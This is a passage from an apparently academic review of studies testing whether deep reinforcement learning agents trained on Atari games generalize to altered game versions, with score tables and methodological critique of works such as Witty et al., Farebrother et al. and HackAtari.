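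Nobody knows the best possible score for each altered start, so Witty and colleagues trained a separate control agent on each of the five altered versions. Lee, one of the researchers, later reported the full results in a thesis proposal, *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2020). The table gives scores as percentages of the standard agent's normal score. The middle column shows the scores of an agent whose training games each began with 50 random actions.

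| Start of the game | Standard agent | Agent trained with 50 random actions | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 106 | – |
| After 20 random moves | 94 | 112 | – |
| Taken over from another agent | 15 | 24 | – |
| Taken over from a person | 9 | 13 | – |
| One segment added | 62 | 77 | 94 |
| One to four enemies removed | 38 | 66 | 14 |
| One enemy shifted | 35 | 62 | 74 |
| One to four segments already crossed | 10 | 19 | 77 |
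| Random starting place | 6 | 12 | 90 |

The control agents show that difficulty can't explain the worst failures. When started from random places, an agent trained that way scored 90% of normal, while the standard agent scored 6%. When some segments were already crossed, the figures were 77% and 10%.

The control failed when enemies were removed from Amidar. The agent trained on that version scored only 14%, while the standard agent scored 38% without having trained on it. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so something probably went wrong in the control agent's training, and its score doesn't show what was achievable. The standard agent's 38% is still a poor result for a game that should be easier.

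The control agents also support the reply that the test is unfair. They had the same network and learning algorithm as the standard agent, and four of the five did well on the version they had trained on. The standard agent lacked experience of such starts. But each control agent played the kind of game it had trained on, so these results show that the algorithm can learn the altered versions. They don't show whether it can learn to handle a version it has never played.

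### One crossed segment

In one example, Witty and colleagues marked a single segment as already crossed and changed nothing else. This put the board slightly closer to completion than at a normal start, and a good player would lose at most the reward for that one segment out of 88. The agent's score fell to about a tenth of its normal score.

When they inspected the agent's play after the worst changes, they found that it mostly stood still and often finished a game without crossing a single segment. Knowing that uncrossed segments bring points would be enough to do better. The agent had produced crossed segments in every training game, but it had never encountered one at the start of a game, with the player in the starting position and the rest of the grid untouched.

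This supports the claim that the trained policy has no causal model, because the agent could not apply its experience of crossed segments to a new arrangement. Witty and colleagues compared activity in the network's last layer during the tests and during training games. The agent did worst in states where this activity was furthest from anything in training. They take this to mean that the network did not recognize those states, which might be part of why it failed. That would explain the agent's failure to move, but it is a fault in how the network represents the board, so it is harder to excuse as a lapse in performance.

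At normal starts, the standard agent's value estimates were about right on average. In off-policy and unreachable states they were too high, and the error grew as the score fell. According to Lee's table, the average error, as a percentage of the reward the agent went on to collect, was 1% when a segment had been added, 49% when segments had already been crossed, and 143% when the player started at a random place.

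During training, further corrections would lower an estimate that is too high. The agent gets no further training in a zero-shot test, so if it overestimates the value of staying put, it will not move.

The forecast error also helps show whether a low score is due only to a hard position. In a hopeless position, even a perfect player would score nothing, but a well-informed agent would forecast a score of zero. An agent that forecasts a high score and then scores almost nothing has misjudged its position, however hard that position is.

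### What 50 random actions changed

Witty and colleagues tried several ways to make the agent generalize better. Stopping training earlier helped slightly in some tests. With a shifted enemy, for example, the agent scored 40% of normal after 40 million actions, compared with 35% after 50 million. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers, which combine information from across the screen, raised that figure to 47% without making normal play worse. Both results suggest that the agent failed partly because it had fit the standard game too closely.

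The largest gain came from beginning each training game with 50 random actions. Witty and colleagues describe an almost twofold increase in reward for human starts and all five unreachable conditions. Lee's figures support this for four of the five conditions, with scores rising from 35% to 62% for the shifted enemy and from 38% to 66% with enemies removed. Scores rose by only about a quarter for the added segment and by less than half for human starts. The agent also scored slightly higher than before in the normal game.

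Random moves from the normal start lead only to reachable states, so the agent improved on unreachable starts by training on more reachable ones. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In one example, an agent must move to the centre of a cross from one of its four ends, and each starting point has its own background colour. An agent that makes only the best moves always goes the same way on the same colour. It can learn to choose its move by colour instead of position, and then it fails on a background it has not seen. If training also covers the other positions on each background, the colour no longer predicts the move.

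Something similar could happen in Amidar. A fully trained agent plays almost the same opening every time, so any screen detail that always accompanies a move can become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action without being the reason for it. Random openings remove some of these coincidences.

Weltevrede and colleagues also found that exploring widely is not enough for good generalization. In a grid of four rooms, DQN agents that explored more throughout training visited more states but learned less accurate values for them, and generalized worse than agents that explored only at the start of each game and then played normally. Amidar fits this pattern, since the random openings also reduced the error in the agent's estimates, from 143% of the reward to 63% for random starting places.

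However, their agents learned from 200 different room layouts, while the Amidar agent learned from one. In Amidar's worst cases, 50 random actions gave a small gain in absolute terms, from 10% to 19% with segments already crossed and from 6% to 12% with random starting places, while the control agents reached 77% and 90%. More varied training helped, as the unfair-test reply predicts, but this much variety left most of the problem in place. The improved agent made the same kinds of mistakes less often, which still fits the claim that it has no causal model.

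### States that training could never reach

Witty and colleagues insisted on testing agents in unreachable states because even an agent with no neural network could pass any test of repetition and interpolation. It would need only a table of every reachable state and the value of each action in it, and enough exploration to fill in the table correctly. Most observers would not say that this agent generalizes, because it has no way to work out values for states outside the table. A shorter version of the study, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Witty, Lee and colleagues, concludes that only extrapolation distinguishes such a table from an agent that generalizes.

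The same property makes the test look unfair, since no training reward could depend on what the agent does in a state that no policy can reach. This is compatible with the table argument, which is about what a test can reveal rather than what training can produce. The two arguments conflict only when someone uses a failure in an unreachable state to judge the learning method as well as the trained agent.

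"Unreachable" also covers different cases. The crossed segment at the start of an Amidar game is a new combination of things the agent met constantly, under rules it had seen at work in every game. A wall in the middle of the Breakout screen is stranger, though the ball already bounced off walls at the sides. Juggling requires the agent to choose between balls, which the standard game never did. The complaint about missing experience is weakest for the crossed segment and strongest for Juggling, and a single verdict on "altered games" would miss this difference.

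The Amidar scores also pose a difficulty for the argument that the test is unfair. When the agent took over from a human player, it scored 9% of normal, although the game was unaltered and the agent could have reached the same state itself. Some of the loss may be due to segments that the person had already crossed, and Witty and colleagues trained no control agent for these starts. But the agent also overestimated the reward it would go on to collect by 67%. This failure occurred in an ordinary game that someone else had started, so altering the game did not cause it. One could still argue that the agent seldom reached such states in training. But that would attribute the failure to how little the agent explored once it had a policy that scored well, rather than to limits in the training configuration.

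## The games' own modes, and what retraining shows

In the Breakout and Amidar tests, the researchers chose the alterations themselves, and someone who expects agents to be brittle can keep altering a game until an agent fails. Farebrother and colleagues avoided this problem by testing DQN on variations that the games' designers had made for human players decades earlier. The Atari 2600 had switches for choosing a game's mode and difficulty. Machado and colleagues had recently added these options to the ALE, which until then ran only the default version of each game. They call each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour, and the ALE offered 414 flavours of 48 games.

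The console's limited hardware kept the flavours of a game similar. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) uses flavours of five games as a series of related tasks, and states that a new mode or difficulty typically changes how the game unfolds without adding objects.

Farebrother and colleagues still had to pick from the list. They settled on nine altered flavours of four games, where m1d0 stands for mode 1 at difficulty 0 and m0d0 is the default:

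- In Freeway, mode 1 adds buses and more traffic and makes every vehicle faster. Mode 4 keeps the default vehicles, but some of them speed up and slow down. At difficulty 1, a collision sends the chicken back to the start instead of back one lane.
- In Hero, the player works through a maze to rescue a trapped miner, then moves on to a harder maze. The default game starts at level 1 and mode 1 at level 5, and mode 2 starts later still.
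- In Breakout, mode 12 hides the bricks, which flash into view for a moment when the ball hits one.
- In Space Invaders, mode 1 makes the player's shields slide from side to side, and mode 9 hides the aliens until a shot hits one. Difficulty 1 widens the player's ship, so it is easier to hit.

### Zero-shot scores and their controls

After 50 million frames on the default flavours, DQN scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders. The table compares the scores of these agents on the altered flavours, with their weights frozen, to those of control agents trained for 50 million frames on the altered flavour itself. The first two columns give averages and standard deviations over five runs. The last column gives the score from repeating the best single joystick action for the whole game.

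| Flavour | Default agent, zero-shot | Control, trained from scratch | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 ± 1.0 | 29.9 ± 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | 82.1 ± 89.3 | 1,425.2 ± 1,755.1 | 75.8 |
| Hero m2d0 | 33.9 ± 38.7 | 326.1 ± 130.4 | 12.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 ± 11.1 | 67.6 ± 32.4 | 1.8 |
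| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 ± 88.3 | 753.6 ± 31.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 ± 61.4 | 698.5 ± 31.3 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 ± 75.1 | 518.0 ± 16.7 | 174.6 |

The drop is easiest to interpret in Freeway m4d0 and in Space Invaders with moving shields. The controls scored about as well on these flavours as DQN did on the defaults, so the altered games were no harder to learn. But the default agent scored only about half as much as the control in Freeway and a third as much in Space Invaders. When the Space Invaders ship was also wider, the default agent did worse than an agent that repeats one action.

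The comparison is less clear in other games. In Freeway's mode 1, the control nearly failed. It averaged 4.8 with a standard deviation of 9.3, roughly what one good run and four runs near zero would produce. In Hero, the control scored 1,425 in mode 1, compared with 9,034 in the default game, so much of the default agent's drop probably comes from mode 1 being harder. The default agent had also never seen level 5, because it reached only level 3 or 4 in training. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 adds few new mechanics, and suggest that the agent may have memorized paths through the levels it knew.

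They also tested copies of the network saved every 500,000 frames during training. In Freeway's mode 1, the zero-shot score rose at first and then fell, while the score on the default game kept improving. The agent therefore learned something early on that carried over to mode 1, then lost it with further training on the default game. This is consistent with the unfair-test reply, since training rewarded only the default score. The other three games did not show this rise and fall.

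### A stronger agent on 72 variants

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, tested every variant of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, 72 in all. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, is a descendant of DQN with several improvements. They trained a specialist on each variant for 200 million steps and tuned its learning settings separately. They then tested the default game's agent on the other variants, first with frozen weights and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. These are six of the results:

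| Variant | Specialist, 200M steps | Default agent, zero-shot | Default agent, fine-tuned for 10M steps | From scratch, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic (m1d0) | 25.8 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 5.9 |
| Freeway, varying speeds (m4d0) | 33.3 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Freeway, harsher collisions (m0d1) | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 247 | 22 | 70 | 6 |
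| Breakout, ball passes through bricks | 386 | 317 | 385 | 203 |
| Space Invaders, wider ship | 1,939 | 106 | 1,499 | 315 |

The specialist scored 25.8 in Freeway's mode 1, so a good score was possible there, which the 2018 control could not establish. The default agent's score of almost zero was therefore a real failure.

But the default agent did well in some variants. In Freeway, it lost nothing when the penalty for collisions increased. In Breakout, it kept 82% of the specialist's score when the ball went straight through the bricks, although this changes a basic rule of the game. In both variants the screen looks much as it did in training, and dodging cars and following the ball still work. The agent did far worse when the bricks were hidden, which changes the picture but not how the ball moves. These cases suggest that appearance matters more than rules, but there are exceptions, such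 as Freeway with varying speeds, where the agent lost almost half its score although the vehicles look the same.

Rusu and colleagues did not test that pattern. Their statistical analysis sorted the variants by the designers' factors, such as traffic density or hidden aliens, and found that the factors interact, so the loss from two changes together is not the sum of the separate losses. They also report the average of the three best agents from each tuning search, which inflates their scores. Some specialists were clearly poor. In Timed Breakout, where a clock replaces the score on the screen, the default agent scored 117 without further training and the specialist only 72.

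### Dropout and a penalty on large weights

If the agents had fitted their default games too closely, standard remedies for overfitting should help. Farebrother and colleagues tried two of them on DQN. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, so that the network can't depend on a few of them. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights, so that training minimizes

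prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

with λ set to 0.0001. The dropout rate was 5% in the early layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer.

Together they lowered scores on the default games, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout. On the altered flavours, the zero-shot score rose from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields and from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway m4d0. It fell from 43 to 31 in Breakout with hidden bricks and barely changed in Hero's mode 2.

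The greatest apparent success is in Freeway's mode 1, where the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 at difficulty 0 and from 0.1 to 4.4 at difficulty 1. Both new scores beat the controls, but they are about what an agent gets by repeating one action, presumably moving up. The regularized network may therefore have learned little more than a stronger tendency to go up. The researchers had also chosen the strength of both remedies partly by checking zero-shot scores on Freeway, which biases the comparison in that game's favor.

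### What fine-tuning recovered

Farebrother and colleagues then let the networks go on learning in the altered flavours. Some had trained on the default game without regularization and some with it. The table compares them with networks that started from random weights, after 10 million and 50 million frames on the new flavour:

| Flavour | From scratch, 10M | Fine-tuned, 10M | Regularized, then fine-tuned, 10M | From scratch, 50M | Fine-tuned, 50M | Regularized, then fine-tuned, 50M |
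|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 4.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Hero m1d0 | 327 | 221 | 323 | 1,425 | 497 | 4,105 |
| Hero m2d0 | 116 | 74 | 85 | 326 | 93 | 211 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 48.2 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 204 | 618 | 702 | 754 | 926 | 1,034 |
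| Space Invaders m1d1 | 194 | 483 | 657 | 699 | 799 | 920 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 173 | 355 | 519 | 518 | 574 | 583 |

In Space Invaders, earlier training clearly helped. After 10 million frames with moving shields, the fine-tuned network scored three times as much as one that started from random weights. In Hero, however, the network trained without regularization learned more slowly than one that started from random weights. In Breakout, the unregularized network's score fell from 43.4 to 11.5 after 10 million frames of retraining.

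Regularization's main benefit in the study was to make fine-tuning much more reliable. Part of its advantage over training from scratch disappears when the frames spent on the default game are counted, which bring the regularized network's total to 100 million. A network trained from scratch on the altered flavour for 100 million frames scored nearly as high in Space Invaders with moving shields (980, against 1,034 for the regularized network) and higher in Hero's mode 1 (5,027 against 4,105). It scored much lower in Freeway's mode 1 (7.5 against 25.4) and in Breakout with hidden bricks (55.2 against 96.1). The default training has to happen only once, so its benefit grows with each new flavour.

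### What faster relearning shows

Farebrother and colleagues tested which part of the earlier training helped. They repeated the fine-tuning but kept only the regularized network's three early, convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and gave the later layers random weights. In Space Invaders with moving shields, this network scored 669 after 10 million frames, compared with 702 for the network that kept all its layers, so most of the head start in that mode came from the visual layers.

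The opposite happened in Freeway's mode 1, where the network scored 0.0 after 10 million frames when it kept only its early layers and 20.2 when it kept everything. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that earlier training made the agent inclined to go up. Freeway gives points only when the chicken gets across, so an agent with that inclination finds rewards, and can learn from them, much sooner than one that moves at random. An agent could have that inclination without knowing anything about cars.

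*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) provides stronger evidence that visual layers are reusable. The researchers trained one large network on recorded play from the default versions of 40 games, then kept its visual layers and gave the rest random weights. After only 3 million frames of training on Freeway's mode 1, Hero's mode 1 and Breakout's mode 12, this network did better than the same network starting with all its weights random, and better than the 2018 DQN did after 50 million frames. That comparison used two runs per game. The method did not work on a new game, Space Invaders, and the researchers guess that the agent explored too poorly to learn.

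Tests that transfer the whole network can't separate the contribution of the learned values from that of the visual representation. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about an earlier result with Rainbow, in which both were transferred to the new mode. It therefore tests whether the representation transfers by itself, with a random representation as the baseline.

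More varied training also helps, as we would expect if the test is unfair. In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an actor-critic agent trained on several variants of one game before playing the others. With the same total amount of training data, agents trained on more variants did better on the ones they had never played. Some of that advantage could remain after 200 million frames of fine-tuning.

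### Breakout with a rectangle in the background

Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg found a way to test whether an agent's policy still works when its score has collapsed. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, they trained A3C on standard Breakout, then made four versions with background shapes that didn't affect the ball. One had a brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place, another had a square that jumped between three positions, the third had green lines, and the last had diagonal lines on the left.

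The agent that had scored over 400 points on the standard game never scored more than 3 on any of these. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four ways of fine-tuning the old network, such as retraining all of it or freezing the first three layers and retraining the rest, with 60 million frames each. None was faster than training from scratch, and some were slower. With the fixed rectangle, networks that started from random weights reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones had difficulty passing 200.

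They then left the policy unchanged and trained an image translator to turn each frame of an altered game into a frame of the original. The translator learns from two sets of frames, one from each version of the game, collected by an untrained agent. One network translates altered frames into original ones and another translates them back. Further networks learn to tell translated frames from real ones, while the translators learn to produce frames that those networks classify as real. Because the frames in the two sets are not paired, the training also requires that a frame translated there and back match the frame it started as.

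For this test they used an agent that had trained until it scored about 300, which took 43 million frames:

| Altered game | Frozen agent, altered frames | Same agent, translated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Jumping square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

The translator sometimes left out the ball or some of the bricks, or smudged the bricks. The scores are also best cases, because Gamrian and Goldberg had the agent play with each version of the translator and kept the version that scored highest. That choice uses rewards from the altered game, so the test isn't strictly zero-shot. With a different type of translator, the same agent scored only 26 points on the fixed rectangle but 360 on the jumping square.

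### Failing to see and failing to know what to do

The same weights scored 3 points on the altered frames and 362 on translated ones. The network therefore still had what it needed to return the ball when its score collapsed, and it failed because of how it processed an unfamiliar picture. Inferring from poor play that the agent has no causal model overlooks this kind of failure.

In the same experiment, an agent with a demonstrably good policy relearned no faster than a network with random weights. This makes slow relearning weaker evidence against the reply that the test is unfair. Gamrian and Goldberg attribute the slow relearning to overfitting. Another possible reason is that a fully trained A3C agent is nearly certain of its moves and so explores too little to correct them.

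The translated scores don't show that the agent had a causal model, though. A translator that removes the rectangle restores the game the agent trained on, so the agent never has to work out what a change would do. But if a translator redrew a raised paddle on its usual row, the agent would still aim for the column that suits that row, which is the wrong one for the real paddle. To play well, the agent would need some knowledge of how the ball and paddle meet, which it couldn't get from a picture of the old game.

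Even ignoring the rectangle takes some knowledge. A block the size of a brick in the middle of the screen might well deflect the ball, and a person would probably learn that it doesn't by watching the ball pass through it. The translator also learned what to erase by training on about 100,000 frames of the altered game, though the policy itself needed no retraining.

One agent showed both kinds of failure on Road Fighter, a Nintendo car-racing game. It scored over 10,000 points on level 1 but 0 on levels 2, 3 and 4, which have different scenery and road widths but the same rules. With translated frames it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. It drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, as it had learned to do on level 1. Visual errors again caused some of the remaining shortfall. The translator painted bonus cars red, like ordinary traffic, so the agent avoided cars worth 1,000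 points each, and it crashed into cars the translator had left out. But level 4 also has sudden turns that level 1 lacks, and the agent would not have known how to take them even with a perfect translation.

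## Making the game easier, with people as the comparison

It was not entirely clear how much of the agents' drop in score on the later levels of Road Fighter and Hero was due to difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this doubt by making games easier, or at least no harder.

One argument is that a lower score on a harder variant proves little about an agent's understanding, because people's scores fall there too. But if people find a variant no harder than the original, a player with the right policy should do about as well on it as before. An agent whose score collapses on such a variant must have learned a policy that relied on some feature of the training configuration unrelated to playing well. The comparison with people is used to check that the variant is no harder.

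Unfamiliarity remains a possible cause, since a road full of parked cars is easy to cross but unlike any picture in the agent's training.

### Editing the console's memory

The ALE doesn't come with the source code of the games, so researchers can't simply rewrite them. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the console's working memory while the game runs. It overwrites the memory cells that earlier researchers had found to hold the position, colour or visibility of each object on the screen.

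In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Writing the same number into all the cells that control the cars' movement makes the cars drive in step. HackAtari can also stop the cars, so that the chicken can cross safely at any time. A Frostbite variant keeps the ice floes still, so the player doesn't have to land on a moving target. In Space Invaders, HackAtari changes only the position of the shields, shifting them by one or three pixels.

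Finding the right cell takes care. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. The game doesn't use a new value in cell 50 and replaces it a moment later. HackAtari makes some changes at every step and others only at the start of a game, such as swapping the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. It can also change what earns reward.

Unlike the remakes of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, these are the original games running in the usual emulator, so researchers can test agents that other laboratories trained. But the researchers again chose the alterations themselves.

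### What happened to the scores

The 2025 study covers 17 games. Delfosse and colleagues put the number of variants at 30 in one place and 32 in another, and their itemized list has 32. They tested six agents that learn from pixels. Four belong to the DQN family: DQN itself, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, train a policy directly, as A3C does. The researchers trained the PPO agents themselves, for 200 million frames, and took the others from public collections. With weights frozen and sticky actions on, each agent played 30 games of every version. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarter of the games and average the rest. Here are some of them, with the original score first and the altered score second:

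| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, floes rearranged | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields shifted 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders, shields shifted 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
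| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The Freeway result is the most striking. Holding the joystick up would get the chicken across a road of parked cars, yet DQN never crossed it, and C51, i-DQN and MDQN also scored 0 or close to it. This task is too easy for difficulty to explain the scores, so no human comparison is needed.

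IMPALA, however, crossed the road slightly more often than before. In another variant, where the cars stop at the edge, PPO, C51 and MDQN beat their normal scores, with PPO rising from 31 to 39, but IMPALA fell to 11. These agents all learned on the same game and scored about the same on it, but their policies must have differed in ways that the normal scores didn't reflect.

Results on the other games are mixed too. Shifting the shields by one pixel lowered DQN's score by more than two thirds but did not lower PPO's. Red bricks did little harm, but a red paddle and ball ruined the performance of both DQN and PPO. In the easier version of Star Gunner, DQN and IMPALA scored four to five times as much, whereas PPO lost 86% of its score. The abstract's claim that agents "systematically exhibit huge performance drops" on simpler games describes the general tendency well enough, but it leaves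 out the cases where scores held up or rose.

### A formula for the change

To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues calculate a performance change,

PC = ((M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)) / |M_old − R_old|,

where M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and "old" and "new" stand for the original and altered game. A value of 0 means no change, +100% means that the player's lead over random play has doubled, and −100% means that the player now does no better than random play.

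By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that were also in the human study. On raw scores the count would be 9, so subtracting random play presumably pushed one more game past the 50% mark. IMPALA was still the most robust of the six agents. DQN lost more than half its raw score on 13 of the games and PPO on 11. Delfosse and colleagues' poster for the paper reports average drops of 0.5 to 1.4 for the six pixel agents on the human-normalized scale, where 1 is the human reference level.

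Subtracting random play corrects for a variant that hands out free points, but not for one in which every success is worth more. Asterix shows the difference. Random play earns 219 points in the original and 2,062 in the variant, about 9.4 times as many. IMPALA went from 3,543 to 240,218, so its change is

((240,218 − 2,062) − (3,543 − 219)) / (3,543 − 219) ≈ 70.6,

or more than 7,000%. If the whole rise in the random score comes from more generous scoring, an agent that played exactly as well as before would already show a gain of about 840%. PPO's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, which the formula turns into a loss of 58%. In the original game's points, however, PPO would have lost about 96% of its lead over random play. The formula therefore exaggerates gains in Asterix and understates losses.

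It also treats strong and weak players differently. Pong ends at 21 points, so agents that score 18 to 20 can hardly improve, no matter how easy the variant is. A beginner who barely beats random play can double that small lead with a few lucky rallies. This matters for the human study because most participants were beginners.

### Agents that start from a list of objects

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that don't have to find the objects in the pixels. All of them learned with PPO, so they differ from the pixel agent mainly in their input. One gets a mask that shows where the objects are but not their colours. Another gets image planes that encode the objects. The third, SCoBots, works from symbolic descriptions of objects and chooses actions through intermediate concepts that a person can read.

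Recolouring barely affected the agents with masks or planes. When the player in Boxing turned red, pixel PPO fell from 99 to −1, while the masked agent stayed at 96. With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, the agent using planes scored 390, against 371 in the original game. These agents trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as pixel PPO. As with Gamrian and Goldberg's translated frames, pixel PPO failed at red Breakout because of how it processed the picture, since the same learning algorithm plays well when its input contains no colour.

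Object-based inputs helped much less when the change went beyond appearance. When the two boxers' starting positions were swapped, the masked agent's score dropped from 96 to −65, while pixel PPO scored 57. In Bank Heist with two police cars, every pixel agent and every agent with masks or planes scored 0, while SCoBots scored 108, down from 720.

SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, the best record in the study, and their average drop on the human-normalized scale was only 0.2. Part of this comes from their design, because they receive no information about colour and so a colour change can't affect them. They also started from lower scores. In the original games, SCoBots scored 21 in Breakout and 116 in Amidar, where pixel PPO scored 391 and 1,052. (Their score and margin of error are exactly the same in Bowling as in Boxing, probably because of a copying mistake.) An agent that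 plays badly can be steady without understanding much, so the result on those 9 games is better evidence for the value of a good input than for causal knowledge.

### Fifteen minutes of practice

People improved on most of the 15 games when they moved to the altered version, but did worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze. By the study's own logic, the agents' losses on Ms. Pac-Man aren't evidence that they lack understanding, because people found that variant harder too. PPO's score there fell from 7,225 to 357, and the added difficulty is one possible explanation.

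Delfosse and colleagues give the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. If each person played one game, there were about nine people per game. The analysis takes each person's interquartile mean and then averages across people, so everybody counts equally however many games they finished. With groups this small, one gifted player can still shift the result. Delfosse and Blüml list the paper as a preprint, with presentations at two workshops in 2025. Journal reviewers tend to catch errors like the mismatched participant totals.

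The order of play is a bigger problem. Everyone played the original first and the variant second, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the easier game. A beginner will probably score higher in the second session even if the game hasn't changed, and these players started far below expert scores, with much room to improve. The study needed half of the players to start with the variant, or a group that played the original twice.

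People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' weights stayed frozen. This made the human test closer to fine-tuning than to the zero-shot test the agents took. Only people's first game or two on the variant would be a fair comparison with the agents.

Giving the agents the same 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames at 60 frames a second, probably would not have been enough, though. Farebrother and colleagues' DQN still played Freeway's mode 1 badly after 10 million frames of fine-tuning, or nearly two days of play. People clearly adapt faster, but because only they had those 15 minutes, the study can't show that they arrived with a policy that already suited the variant, which the argument required.

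For some variants, none of this matters much. The old strategy still works when the cars are stopped or the paddles are red, as anyone can verify from the rules. The human data matter most where the effect on difficulty is unclear, as with restricted firing in River Raid or the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, but practice effects are hardest to rule out in those games.

### When easier means fewer points

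The 2024 study was smaller, with as few as three people per game, but it included control agents, which matter for the reply that the test is unfair. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on the originals and others on the variants. The middle columns of the table show each kind of agent's score on the variant.

| Variant | PPO on the original | Same PPO on the variant | PPO trained on the variant | People, original | People, variant |
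|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars in step | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, floes held still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
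| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The controls did well in the first six rows, so PPO can learn these variants when it trains on them, and this fits the unfair-test reply. The loss with still floes was only about 15%, but the agent had hardly learned Frostbite to begin with. People's scores dropped only in one-armed Boxing, to slightly below random play. They did better in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, unlike the larger group in 2025, but there were few players, and the spread among them was nearly as large as their average.

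In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, the frozen agents scored nothing on the easier versions, and so did agents trained on those versions. Removing the monkeys, falling coconuts and barrels clears a person's way to the top of the level, but it can make the game harder for a learning program because enemies are also a source of points. In Kangaroo, an agent can score more by punching monkeys than by reaching the joey it is supposed to rescue. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO never learned to finish the level because it never received a reward for doing so.

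This changes how to interpret the worst collapses in the 2025 study. Pixel PPO went from 13,525 points to 0 in Kangaroo without dangers, and from 1,836 to 0 in Seaquest without enemies, where points come mainly from shooting. An agent that knew how the levels worked could have looked for other ways to score. But training had rewarded it for fighting, and HackAtari removed everything it could fight. People knew what the game was about, or could guess it from the picture of a kangaroo and her young, so they had a goal that still applied after the change. The score of 0 shows that the agent had no such goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent could predict what a punch or a jump does.

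The controls also show that the human comparison measures only how easy a variant is for people. A variant that is easier for a player who already knows where the points are can be harder for one who must find them by chance. This may also explain why the control agent failed in Amidar with fewer enemies.

### Hiding what people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of people's ease with a game depends on knowledge from outside it, by redrawing a game so that familiar things no longer looked familiar.

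The researchers began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what each object was, and needed two minutes and 6,500 key presses. The researchers also tested a learning program that seeks out unfamiliar situations, which they chose because the game gives no reward until the end. It took about 4 million actions on either version, because it had no expectations about ladders or princesses for the new textures to disrupt.

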